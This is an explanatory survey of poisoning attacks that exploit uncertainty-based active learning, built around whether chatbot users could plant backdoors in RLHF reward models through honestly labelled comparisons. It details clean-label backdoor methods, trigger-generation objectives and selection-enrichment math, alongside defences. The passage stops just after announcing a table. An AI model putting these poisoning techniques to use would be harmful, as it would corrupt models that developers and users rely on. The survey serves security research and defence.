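# Poisoning reward models through uncertainty-based selection of preference comparisons

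## Reward models, active learning and poisoning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training a language model to write responses that people prefer. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model on many of these preference comparisons to score responses, then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score well. Human judgement is the expensive part, so several research groups have proposed uncertainty sampling, in which annotators see only the comparisons where the current reward model's predictions are least certain.

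Uncertainty-based selection reduces the annotation needed, but it may also give an attacker a way to corrupt the reward model. Suppose a chatbot user submits a prompt designed to be selected. The policy writes two responses, the reward model gives them almost the same score, and the selection rule sends the comparison to a paid annotator, who judges it honestly. The developer then trains the reward model on that judgment. The user has influenced what the reward model learns without changing any labels or code. Could such a user choose prompts so that honest judgments corrupt the model? A similar attack works on image classifiers. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built images that were selected for labelling and planted a hidden fault in the classifier even though their labels were correct. Reward models differ from image classifiers in several ways, some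 of which could prevent the attack altogether.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a preference comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response. The label records only that choice, not whether the annotator cared about the correct name or liked the caveat. Training has to distinguish between such reasons using many comparisons, and the reward model can learn to reward any feature that regularly accompanies the preferred response.

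Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r, and the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the reward gap, the score of A minus the score of B:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a value close to 1. The formula uses only the gap, so adding ten points to every response's score changes no prediction, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Liu and colleagues explain that engineers usually build the scorer by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final output layer with one that produces a single number.

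Training then adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss on one comparison is −log P(winner beats loser), using the natural logarithm. For example, if response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the model assigns A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator picks B.

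The strength of the correction is the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap, which equals the probability the model gave to the result that did not happen. In the example, a win for A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.27, and a win for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. At a gap of 5, an unsurprising label has a strength of less than 0.01. At a gap of zero, the strength is 0.5 whichever response wins. A sensible label therefore moves the model most when the model's prediction was close to even. This is a good reason to spend money on such comparisons, and also for an attacker to want their own comparisons included among them.

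Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference is typically the language model before this stage, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may drift away from the reference and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Imperfect reward models have such weaknesses even without an attacker, and poisoning would add one that the attacker chose.

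### Active learning and its scores

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learning system picks its own training examples. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes its common form as a cycle. The developer starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled items. A selector, made up of the current model and a scoring rule (the acquisition function), ranks the pool. The top items go into a labelling queue, annotators label them, and the developer adds them to the training set and retrains the model. The retrained model becomes part of the selector for the next round, so an attacker who has tuned an item to one version of the model may face a different version by then.

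Uncertainty sampling needs fewer labels because it skips items whose labels would be redundant. Settles shows this on 400 artificial points, drawn equally from two clusters. A simple classifier trained on 30 random points reached 70% accuracy on the rest, because most of those 30 lay far from the border between the clusters and did little to locate it. With 30 points picked by uncertainty sampling, all near the border, accuracy was 90%. The gain was smaller on real text, where the task was to separate baseball posts from hockey posts in a collection of 2,000. With 30 labels, accuracy was 81% with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random choice.

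Preference comparisons are an obvious candidate for active learning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) notes that in fields such as medical assistance, a single label may require an expert's knowledge and careful judgement. Active learning also suits what *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls online RLHF, in which developers keep collecting comparisons adaptively instead of relying on a fixed set. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists several methods that already use a reward model's uncertainty to choose what to label.

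How much money this saves is less settled than the toy example suggests. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran the whole cycle on preference data. For each prompt, they drew candidate responses from a set of 30 open-weight language models, estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, selected one pair, obtained a label and retrained the reward model. With as little as one-sixth of the annotated data, they matched or beat fixed methods of pairing responses. But a large language model judged the pairs, and their best selectors used the uncertainty estimates to look for pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. The result therefore supports active selection in general more than it supports sending near-ties to people.

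For a classifier, three scores are in common use. Each takes the model's probabilities for the possible labels and returns a measure of doubt:

- Least confidence is 1 minus the highest probability. A higher value means more doubt.
- Margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. A lower value means more doubt.
- Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over all the labels. A higher value means more doubt.

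With three labels the scores can disagree. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, foxes and dogs, and returns these predictions for two of them:

| | Cat | Fox | Dog | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The entropy of photograph 1 is 0.35 for cat plus 0.35 for fox plus 0.08 for dog, or 0.78. For photograph 2 the terms are 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32, which add up to 1.00, close to the three-label maximum of log 3, or 1.10. A selector choosing one item would take photograph 1 under least confidence or margin and photograph 2 under entropy. Settles explains that entropy does not favour an item when one label is nearly ruled out, whereas the other two scores do favour it if the model cannot separate the remaining labels. Empirical comparisons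 of the scores have given mixed results. An attacker who builds a photograph to look half cat and half fox would get it to the top of the ranking under one score, but it may rank much lower under another.

With only two possible labels, all three scores select the same item, the one whose probability is nearest 0.5. For preference comparisons without ties, this is the pair with the smallest reward gap. Some selectors instead use the amount of disagreement between several reward models.

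### Poisoning, triggers and clean labels

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which someone who controls part of a model's training data inserts or modifies items there. Some attackers want to degrade the model's overall performance. Others use targeted poisoning to cause wrong answers on a few chosen inputs. In backdoor poisoning, attackers plant a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so that the trained model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. A backdoor attack therefore also requires someone to put the trigger into an input after training.

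Getting items into training data is often easy. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe outsiders who put corrupted files on the web for data-collecting programs to find, and others who send material directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Unlabelled data is easier to poison than labelled data because, as Carlini (2021) notes in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, developers review it less strictly. He manipulated models by adding crafted items that made up 0.1% of the dataset. His models learned from unlabelled items that no human had checked, whereas in active learning an annotator looks at every item before the model trains on it and should catch a crude forgery.

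Clean-label poisoning gets past that check. The attacker supplies items that honest annotators label correctly, and the correctly labelled items do the damage. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to make them without any trigger. Their attacker chooses a target image, say a particular fish that the classifier should take for a dog, and a base image of a dog. The attacker then looks for an image x that minimises

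‖f(x) − f(target)‖² + β‖x − base‖²

where f is the network's internal representation of an image just before its final layer. The left-hand term pulls x towards the fish inside the network, and the right-hand term keeps it looking like the dog to a person. An annotator writes "dog". When the developer retrains, the classifier's boundary shifts to put x among the dogs, and the fish, which sits right beside x in the network's representation, goes with it.

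In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a public network on 900 dog images and 900 fish images, plus one poisoned image. They repeated this for 1,099 different targets and succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The success rate was perfect partly because the layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it was bound to fit the poisoned image too. When they retrained a whole network, a single poisoned image no longer moved the boundary, because the network's earlier layers changed and grouped the image with others of its class again. They then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, and succeeded up to 60% of the time. The attacker in these experiments knew the model and its parameters but not the training data.

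Backdoors were harder to plant with clean labels, meaning that the poisoned images are labelled correctly. The original method added a trigger to a few images of various things and labelled them all as, say, birds. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that such images are easy to find by inspection. They hid 100 of them among 50,000, ranked the whole set by how poorly the labels matched the predictions of a small classifier trained on clean data, and found about 20 of the 100 in the top 300. But when they put the trigger only on correctly labelled birds, the attack failed. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class of image. A classifier can recognise these birds by their features, so it learns little from the trigger, a patch in the corner of the image.

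Their remedy was to make the birds hard for a classifier to recognise. Before applying the trigger, they distorted each image slightly, either by blending it towards another class with a generative model or by adding a small perturbation that raised the error of a separately trained classifier. People could still see a bird, but the classifier trained on these images had few usable features to learn from, so it learned the trigger instead.

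This result partly explains why active learning attracts poisoners. A clean-label backdoor works best on items that are hard for the model and easy for people, and a selector picks items that are hard for the model. However, a perturbation that raises the error may leave a classifier confidently wrong, for example giving 95% probability to "frog" for a picture of a bird, and such an item scores low on all three measures of uncertainty. The attacker therefore has to take separate steps to get the poisoned items selected.

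How well this works depends on what the attacker can see of the selector. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which small change to an item will raise its score. A grey-box attacker sees only confidence scores, but can use them to compute entropy, margin or least confidence exactly for any item submitted as a test. A black-box attacker sees only the final answer, such as "bird" or "frog", and has to guess how uncertain the model was. NIST defines these terms more broadly. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, and its grey-box category covers any partial knowledge. Under any of these definitions, an outsider is someone who can submit inputs but cannot change labels, code or parameters. A chatbot user may have less than black-box access to the selector, because the chatbot returns the policy's responses but no output from the reward model.

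### Four conditions for the attack

An outsider can poison a reward model in this way only if four conditions hold at once.

The attack requires that an outsider can place items in the pool, so the developer must draw the pool from what users submit. Someone who attacks an image classifier uploads a finished item. A preference comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, and an ordinary user writes only the prompt, so most of the text that the annotator will judge comes from the policy.

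*Selection.* The outsider can raise the uncertainty scores of those comparisons enough to get them into the labelling queue. A comparison that stays in the pool gets no label, so it has no effect on a reward model trained only on labelled comparisons. For near-tie selection, the outsider has to bring the scores of two responses close together, even though someone else's model wrote both responses.

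The attack needs honest annotators to give a particular label. With pictures they almost always will, since almost everyone who sees a bird writes "bird". With preference comparisons, this requirement may conflict with getting the comparison selected, because selection favors pairs of responses that the reward model scores about equally. If the model scores two responses equally and is right about people's preferences, half the annotators will choose each one, and the attacker can't count on either label. Such labels would waste the developer's money but wouldn't steer the model in any particular direction. To steer it, the attacker needs comparisons that the model scores as nearly tied even though most people would prefer the same response. Researchers distinguish ambiguity, the uncertainty that remains because people themselves would disagree, from model ignorance, the uncertainty that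 more data would remove. A small reward gap can come from either, but the attack depends on model ignorance.

The labelled items change the reward model, which in turn changes the policy. An attacker who corrupts an image classifier has corrupted the finished product, whereas a reward model is used to train the policy that users interact with. A fault in the reward model reaches users only if the policy, during training, generates responses that the reward model scores incorrectly, and gains enough reward from them to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

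## How selection concentrates poisoned items

An outsider who controls a tiny part of the pool can end up with a large part of the labelling queue. Three numbers determine how large. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the pool, q the share of the pool that the developer sends for labelling, and s the selection rate, the share of the poisoned items that reach the queue. A pool of N items then contains ρN poisoned ones, of which sρN enter a queue of qN items. Dividing the second number by the third gives

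poisoned share of the queue = sρ / q

The enrichment factor is this share divided by the poisoned share of the pool, so ρ cancels out:

enrichment factor = (sρ / q) / ρ = s / q

Random selection takes poisoned and clean items at the same rate, so on average s equals q and the factor is 1. Since s can't exceed 1, the factor can't exceed 1/q, and an attacker can gain more from the selection rule when the developer labels a smaller fraction of the pool. The poisoned share can at most double if the developer labels half the pool, but it can increase up to a hundredfold if they label 1%.

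### The numbers for an image classifier

Experiments by Zhi and colleagues provide real values for the formula. Their attacker could read the classifier's parameters. The pool was made up of distorted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, a standard set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. In the setting used here, 0.5% of the pool, or 50 images, carried a faint wave pattern as the trigger, and the attacker had used 15 optimisation steps to raise the entropy of each of these images. The selector took 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds. The poisoned shares in this table are calculated from the selection rates that Zhi and colleagues report.

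| Scoring rule | Selection rate, first batch | Poisoned share of first batch | Selection rate, all ten batches | Poisoned share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 45% | 89.4% | 4.5% |
| Margin | 32.4% | 16% | 35.5% | 1.8% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 48% | 95.8% | 4.8% |

Under entropy-based selection, about 45 of the first 100 images sent for labelling were poisoned, an enrichment factor of 89. To get the same share from random selection, the attacker would have had to poison 45% of the pool instead of 0.5%.

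Over the full budget the share dropped to 4.5%, a factor of about 9. The selection rate under entropy was the same after ten batches as after one, so practically all the selected poisoned images were in the first batch, and the next 900 images selected were clean. Zhi and colleagues think that the first round of retraining moved the classifier's boundary and made it less uncertain about the remaining poisoned images. An attacker who can't adjust items after submitting them therefore has a good chance of getting them selected only in the first batch.

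Whether 45% or 4.5% is the more relevant figure depends on how the developer trains. If the developer updates the model on each new batch alone, 45% of the training data is poisoned. If the developer adds the batch to L older, clean items, the poisoned share falls to sρN / (L + qN). With 9,900 older items, the 45 poisoned images would make up 0.45% of the training set. That can still be enough, because some clean-label attacks need only a few dozen poisoned images. Random selection would have let in less than one on average.

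Adding more poison brings diminishing returns. When Zhi and colleagues poisoned 1% of the pool, the selection rate under entropy in the first batch fell to 73.4%. Since ρ and q were then equal, poison filled 73% of the batch, well short of double the earlier 45%. The attacker starts from the most uncertain images of the target class, so the additional 50 poisoned images probably began with lower scores. There were also now as many poisoned images as places in the batch.

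### Boundary points with honest labels

Researchers worried about the selection step long before these experiments. In *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012) considered intrusion detection and spam filtering, where some of the unlabelled data comes from the people the classifier is meant to catch. They described the contest as a game and proposed an "adding attack" and a "deleting attack" on sampling. Both made sampling less efficient for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier.

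Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argued in *Adversarial Active Learning* that security systems especially need active learning, because attackers keep changing their methods and old labels become outdated. They also argued that active learning amplifies existing weaknesses and adds new ones. Their paper described open problems and proposed a software testbed for studying the subject. It also gave a two-dimensional example in which an attacker places points near the classifier's current boundary, where uncertainty sampling will select them.

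Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that the attacker in that example knew the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows in practice, and that the attack seemed to depend on the annotator mislabelling the planted points. They set out to test how well the attack would work with an honest annotator.

Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight line or, in more dimensions, a flat surface. The attacker knew the labelled data, the pool and the current boundary, and added one point per round. The attacker made this point by projecting every available data point onto the boundary, where uncertainty is highest, and choosing the projected point whose label was expected to help the learner least. Uncertainty sampling always selected the planted point because nothing could lie closer to the boundary. With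 190 clean points and one poisoned point in the pool, the formula gives ρ = q = 1/191 and s = 1, so poison fills the whole queue.

In the first experiment, the two classes were round clouds of points centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the best boundary was the vertical axis. The learner started with five labelled points from each class. The simulated annotator labelled every point according to the best boundary, so no label was wrong. After nine queries under attack, the learner's boundary was visibly tilted. Averaged over ten trials, the attack reduced accuracy for roughly the first 15 queries, but the learner then recovered, so the attack only delayed learning. Once the learner's boundary is nearly right, points planted on it also lie close to the best boundary, and correct labels for them may help to refine it.

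The delay was much longer in the second experiment, where the learner had to tell handwritten fives from sixes in the MNIST collection, using 784 pixels as features. Uncertainty sampling was the best of the strategies without the attack and the worst with it. The annotator's honesty is harder to judge here, because some of the planted images were a five and a six superimposed, and the "annotator" was another support vector machine, trained on the full data, that had to return one digit or the other. A person might have refused to label such an image. Miller, Hu and colleagues point out in reviewing earlier attacks that a human annotator who can't classify an item with confidence may reject it and so block the attack.

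These results show that correct labels can harm an active learner when an attacker chooses which items receive them. The attack slowed learning in general but didn't cause any particular error, so the results don't show that an attacker can control what the learner gets wrong. The attacker also had to see the learner's current decision boundary before every query.

### Mixing in other selection rules

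Miller, Hu and colleagues also tested a defence in which, with probability p, the learner chose the item with the highest expected utility instead of using uncertainty sampling. To compute an item's expected utility, the learner retrains once for each possible label, as if the item had received that label, and measures how much probability the new model gives to the known labels and to the old model's predictions for unlabelled items. It then averages the results, weighting each by the label's current probability.

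Accuracy under attack improved steadily in both experiments as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without an attack, varying p within that range made little difference. Always selecting by expected utility gave the fastest early progress but a worse final boundary, and in the two-dimensional experiment the learner kept picking items from the same class. Purely random selection withstood the attack, but in two dimensions it ended up less accurate than the mixtures, and on the digits it did poorly when there was no attack.

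This test favoured the defence because the attacker chose points with the lowest expected utility, which a learner looking for the highest was bound to avoid. An attacker who expected the mixture could look for items that score well on both measures.

Random mixing is simpler, and its protection doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's method. Suppose the developer draws a share m of the queue at random and fills the rest by uncertainty. On average a share ρ of the random part is poisoned. In the worst case all of the uncertain part is. Together these give

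poisoned share of the queue ≤ (1 − m) + mρ

With half the queue drawn at random and 0.5% of the pool poisoned, the cap on the poisoned share of the queue is 50.25%. But the queue also can't contain more poisoned items than the pool does, so the share can never exceed ρ/q. The cap gives no protection if ρ is smaller than (1 − m)q, because the uncertainty slots then outnumber the poisoned items, and every poisoned item could enter the queue without the share reaching the cap.

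The image experiment above is such a case. Over the full budget of 1,000 labels, a half-random queue would have 500 uncertainty slots for 50 poisoned images. Those images could make up at most 5% of the queue, so a cap of about 50% has no effect. The developer would have to draw more than 95% of the queue at random before the cap took effect, which would give up nearly all the benefit of active learning. In the first batch, which has 100 places, the cap takes effect once more than half are random. At m = 0.75 the cap is 25.4%, compared with the 45% calculated for pure entropy sampling. Mixing can also exclude poisoned items that rank too low for the reduced number of uncertainty slots, but well-optimised items rank near the top.

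This also helps explain why mixing worked in the experiments of Miller, Hu and colleagues. Their learner labelled one item per round and their attacker planted one per round, so the attacker could fill every uncertainty slot and lost an opportunity with each slot that mixing removed. At p = 0.75, the attacker could still reach only about a quarter of the labels.

A different defence, which Zhi and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is to switch at random between several scoring rules, or combine them, so that the attacker can't optimise against any one. Their selection rates give some idea of how well this might work. The attacker optimised only for entropy, yet the least-confidence rule selected more of the poisoned images than entropy did. The margin rule selected about a third of them, which is still an enrichment factor of 32. For a reward model that predicts only which of two responses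 wins, switching among these three rules would make no difference, because with two possible labels they all rank items identically.

### Noise near the boundary in theory

Learning theorists have studied the same concentration effect in a setting where they can prove how much poison a learner can tolerate. In the malicious noise model, each example is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an adversary who knows the learner's state and the adversary's own earlier examples supplies any item with any label. In the active version, the learner sees the item first and requests the label separately. The learner must find a halfspace with an error rate of at most ε on clean data. A halfspace is a classifier that gives one answer on one side of a flat boundary and the other answer on the other side.

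*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) analyses a learner that requests labels only inside a band around its current boundary and narrows the band in each round. For the distributions considered, a narrow band of width b contains a share of the clean data roughly proportional to b. The adversary can put every malicious item inside the band, so the noise rate there can rise from η to as much as a constant times η/b. This increase is the enrichment factor with s = 1 and q proportional to b. If 0.5% of all examples are malicious and the band holds 1% of the clean ones, a third of the items in the band can be malicious.

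The narrow band also limits the damage. The boundaries that the learner is still considering agree on nearly every item outside the band, so the learner only has to choose among them using the items inside, and each round needs only a constant error rate on those items. The band never needs to be much narrower than the target error ε, so the noise rate inside it stays below a fixed level as long as η is a small enough fraction of ε.

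Limiting the number of malicious items isn't enough, because a single one can have enormous influence. The adversary can place a wrongly labelled item close to the true boundary but very far from the origin. At that distance, even a slight rotation shifts the boundary a long way, so the penalty for misclassifying the item can outweigh the penalties on all the clean ones. Awasthi and colleagues therefore remove outliers in every round. They give each item a weight between 0 and 1, keep nearly all of the total weight, and require the weighted items to have low variance in every direction close to the one perpendicular to the current boundary. Clean items in a thin band already meet this requirement, so the procedure mostly reduces the weight of items that lie far out in those directions. It needs no labels, so a developer could run it before paying for any.

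Their theorem holds under these conditions:

- The clean data follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. This means that the mean is zero, the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for a bell curve.
- The true boundary passes through the origin, and every clean label agrees with it.
- The target error ε is below some constant, and the noise rate η is below Cε for another constant C.

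The learner then reaches error ε with high probability in polynomial time. The number of labels it needs grows polynomially with the number of features, but only as a power of log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. No method could tolerate much more noise, since Kearns and Li had shown that no learner can tolerate a malicious rate above ε/(1 + ε). If 0.5% of examples are malicious, for instance, no learner can guarantee an error below about 0.5%. Sampling near the boundary therefore reduces noise tolerance by at most a constant factor, provided that the learner also removes outliers.

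Later work extends the result. Shen and Zhang (2020), in *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, prove a similar tolerance with far fewer labels when only a few of many features matter. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) covers "nasty" noise, where the adversary inspects all the clean examples before choosing which to corrupt. This model is closer to the attack of Zhi and colleagues, in which the attacker searches the pool for the most uncertain images and alters them, while the original model is closer to a chatbot user who can only add prompts.

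An outsider who relies on honest annotators is weaker than either adversary, because both adversaries can choose labels as well as items. But the theorems limit the average error on clean data, and a backdoor hardly affects that average because inputs that contain the trigger almost never occur in the clean distribution. A classifier can therefore meet the guarantee and still misbehave whenever the attacker presents the trigger.

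## Clean-label attacks on classifiers that select their own training data

To plant a clean-label backdoor in an active learner, an attacker needs images that the classifier is uncertain about but people can label easily, and the classifier must learn the trigger from those images. Existing attacks differ mainly in how the attacker finds out what the classifier is uncertain about. Some attackers query the classifier, others have a copy of it, and in one case the attacker needs only the public network on which the owner built the classifier.

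### A trigger learned by querying the victim

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) describes an attack on a classifier that its owner keeps retraining on images from outside. In the paper's example, the classifier is a filter for offensive advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements that carry a faint pattern. The filter is unsure about them, so they go to an annotator, who marks them "acceptable", and the owner retrains the filter on those labels. The attacker then adds the same pattern to racist advertisements, and the filter lets them through.

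This attacker doesn't know the classifier's architecture or parameters, but can ask it to classify images and can submit unlabelled images for retraining. The attacker knows that the owner selects images by margin in the grey-box version of the attack, but doesn't know the selection rule in the black-box version.

The owner checks each image as it arrives and sends it to the annotators if its margin is below 0.3. Because the owner doesn't rank the images or limit how many are selected, planted images don't compete with one another, and an attacker can get more of them selected by submitting more. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried Amazon's SageMaker labelling service in 2020, its default threshold was looser, at 0.5. All their triggered images fell below it, and crowd workers nearly always gave them the intended label.

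To make the trigger, the attacker trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into a pattern. The pattern has to be faint and has to leave the victim unsure. At each step the attacker measures the pattern's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A pattern outside a chosen range receives a penalty, and the attacker doesn't bother to query the victim with it. The range has a lower limit as well as an upper one, because otherwise the generator could shrink the pattern to nothing. If the size is acceptable, the attacker adds the pattern to an image and submits the result to the victim. In the grey-box version the generator then learns to minimise

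loss = sum of size penalties + average of 100 × margin(image + pattern)

The formula adds up the size penalties but averages the margins, so it penalizes one overly visible pattern more than one confident prediction. If the selector doesn't choose an image, the attacker can submit another, but an image that looks wrong to an annotator could expose the attack.

A black-box attacker can't compute the margin, so the loss instead includes a penalty of 10 whenever the victim still classifies the image correctly. This assumes that the victim probably has low confidence on images it misclassifies. The penalty is less precise than the margin because a classifier can also be wrong with high confidence.

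Training the generator took up to about 520,000 queries to the victim classifier. Stopping earlier tended to make the trigger more visible, but not necessarily harder for the victim to learn. Each query looks like ordinary use, but an owner who limits or monitors the number of queries per customer might notice so many. The experiments didn't test the attack against such limits or monitoring.

Finally, the attacker adds the finished trigger to many different images of the target class. The trigger is the same in every image, so the classifier learns to associate it with that class. When using the backdoor, the attacker can make the trigger several times stronger than in training, because no annotator reviews the images at that stage.

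On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the retrained classifier gave the attacker's label to more than 90% of triggered images and lost no accuracy on ordinary ones. In a grey-box attack with Rottweilers as the target class, only 778 triggered images entered a training round of 1.2 million, or about 0.06%. Adding 256 triggered images in each of two rounds worked better than adding 512 in one.

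The black-box attack was weaker on smaller images. After 50 rounds of retraining, its average success rate across all ten possible target classes was 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The size of the network made no consistent difference. On CIFAR-10, the success rates were 82%, 73%, 64% and 78% for networks with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers, respectively.

Most of the planted images in these smaller experiments probably never reached an annotator. In *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), the attackers first put the trigger on every image of the target class to see which ones the owner would select. In an average round, 28 of 5,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images (about 0.6%) and 283 of 7,326 SVHN images (3.9%) entered training. On ImageNet, the figure was 778 Rottweilers, or roughly 60% if that class is of average size (about 1,280 images). The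 ImageNet attacker could see confidence scores, and the ImageNet classifier was initially less accurate (76% against 95% for CIFAR-10), so more of its images may already have been close to the threshold. The black-box attacker succeeded on CIFAR-10 by submitting thousands of images every round. At the same selection rate, an attacker who could plant only 50 would have placed an average of less than one per round in the training set.

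SageMaker also had a feature that let the current model label the images it was confident about and added them to the training data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a trigger to produce confident predictions of the target label, so no annotator would look at the images containing it. They didn't test this.

### A collision in a public feature extractor

An attacker who already knows most of the victim's network does not need half a million queries. Developers with little data often take a large public network, freeze its parameters and use it as a feature extractor, which turns each item into a list of numbers. They then train only a small "head" of one or two layers to convert these features into a label. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) showed that an attacker who knows the extractor can take over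 the labelling queue without knowing the head or the selection rule, and without querying the finished classifier.

For each item x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖

where f is the feature extractor and μ is a fixed list of numbers, the same for every item. The objective closely resembles the one in *Poison Frogs!*, but instead of moving an image of a dog towards the features of one fish, the attacker moves images of dogs, birds, horses and deer towards the same point, μ. To save effort, the attacker starts with items whose features are already close to μ, and uses equal numbers from each class.

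Müller and Böttinger set every number in μ to zero, which they found made the optimisation easier. Ordinary items almost never have all-zero features, so the head is uncertain about items that do. The way a one-layer head computes its output also suggests that it would be uncertain. For each class, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant. If all the features are zero, only the constants remain, so the head gives every class a similar probability unless the constants differ a lot.

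Correct labels then keep the head's predictions uncertain. The annotator calls the first item a dog, the next a bird and the next a horse, but the head receives nearly the same input for all of them. With equal numbers from ten classes, its best prediction is 10% for each class, which has the highest possible entropy. Labelling some poisoned items therefore doesn't make the rest easier to predict, and the selector keeps choosing them. By contrast, the selector in Zhi and colleagues' experiments chose optimised images almost only in the first batch.

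Müller and Böttinger tested the attack on two sets of photographs with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and on recordings of ten spoken commands. The learner started with 20 clean labelled items and then selected 500 more to be labelled, each time taking the item with the highest entropy. The pool it selected from contained 500 poisoned items and a larger number of clean ones.

| Data | Layers in head | Poisoned share of the 500 queries | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
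|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 1 | 100% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| STL-10 | 2 | 86.0% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.2% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 100% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 99.8% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

With random selection, poison would have made up 12.6% of the queries on STL-10 and less than 2% on the other two datasets.

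Much of the most dramatic result, the fall from 86% to 35% on STL-10, may come from wasted labels. With a one-layer head, the learner used all 500 queries on poisoned images and had only its original 20 clean images to learn from. With a two-layer head, 70 of the 500 queries went to clean images, and accuracy fell only to 70%. Müller and Böttinger give no accuracy for a head trained on the 20 clean images alone, so their results don't separate the harm done by the poisoned images from the lack of useful ones. The distinction matters to an attacker because an owner who notices that 500 labels have produced a useless classifier can discard them and start again. The attack also makes the classifier worse at everything rather than at a chosen target, and it gives the attacker no trigger to use later.

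Each poisoned item took between one and two minutes to make on an ordinary processor. The attack depends on the owner keeping the extractor frozen. When Müller and Böttinger trained the extractor along with the head, the effects of the attack disappeared, because training on the poisoned items taught the extractor to tell them apart. They don't consider this a satisfactory defence. A network such as ResNet-50 has over 25 million parameters, and training it on a few hundred items takes a lot of computation and is likely to cause overfitting. The owner would need a large number of labels first, and in the meantime the attacker could fill the queue.

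### Searching for uncertain images with a copy of the model

ALA, an attack by Zhi and colleagues, plants a backdoor and assumes that the attacker can read the classifier's parameters just before it selects its training data. They present ALA as the first framework to poison a classifier through its scoring rule, although both 2021 studies had already manipulated selection.

The attacker first ranks the incoming images by entropy and labels them by hand, starting from the top, until there are enough from the target class. A genetic algorithm then makes the classifier more uncertain about each of these images. It produces 100 variants of the image by adding noise, blurring it or changing its brightness and contrast. The attacker puts the trigger on every variant, computes the entropy of each and keeps the variant with the highest. The attacker then removes the trigger so that it doesn't build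 up between rounds, and repeats the process up to 15 times. This takes about 1,500 evaluations per image, which the attacker can run privately on a copy of the model.

On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the pool poisoned, entropy-based selection selected 29.1% of the triggered images over the full budget after the first step alone, before any optimisation. Random selection selected 7.6%. Five rounds of optimisation raised the entropy-based figure to 75.9%, and fifteen raised it to 89.4%.

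The attacker wants the poisoned images to be selected so that they plant the backdoor, but the attack improved backdoor success less than it improved selection. The next table gives the share of triggered test images that the final classifier assigned to the attacker's class, averaged over all ten target classes. The trigger is the faint wave pattern, after 15 rounds of optimisation. In the last column, the experimenters put every poisoned image into the first batch regardless of its score.

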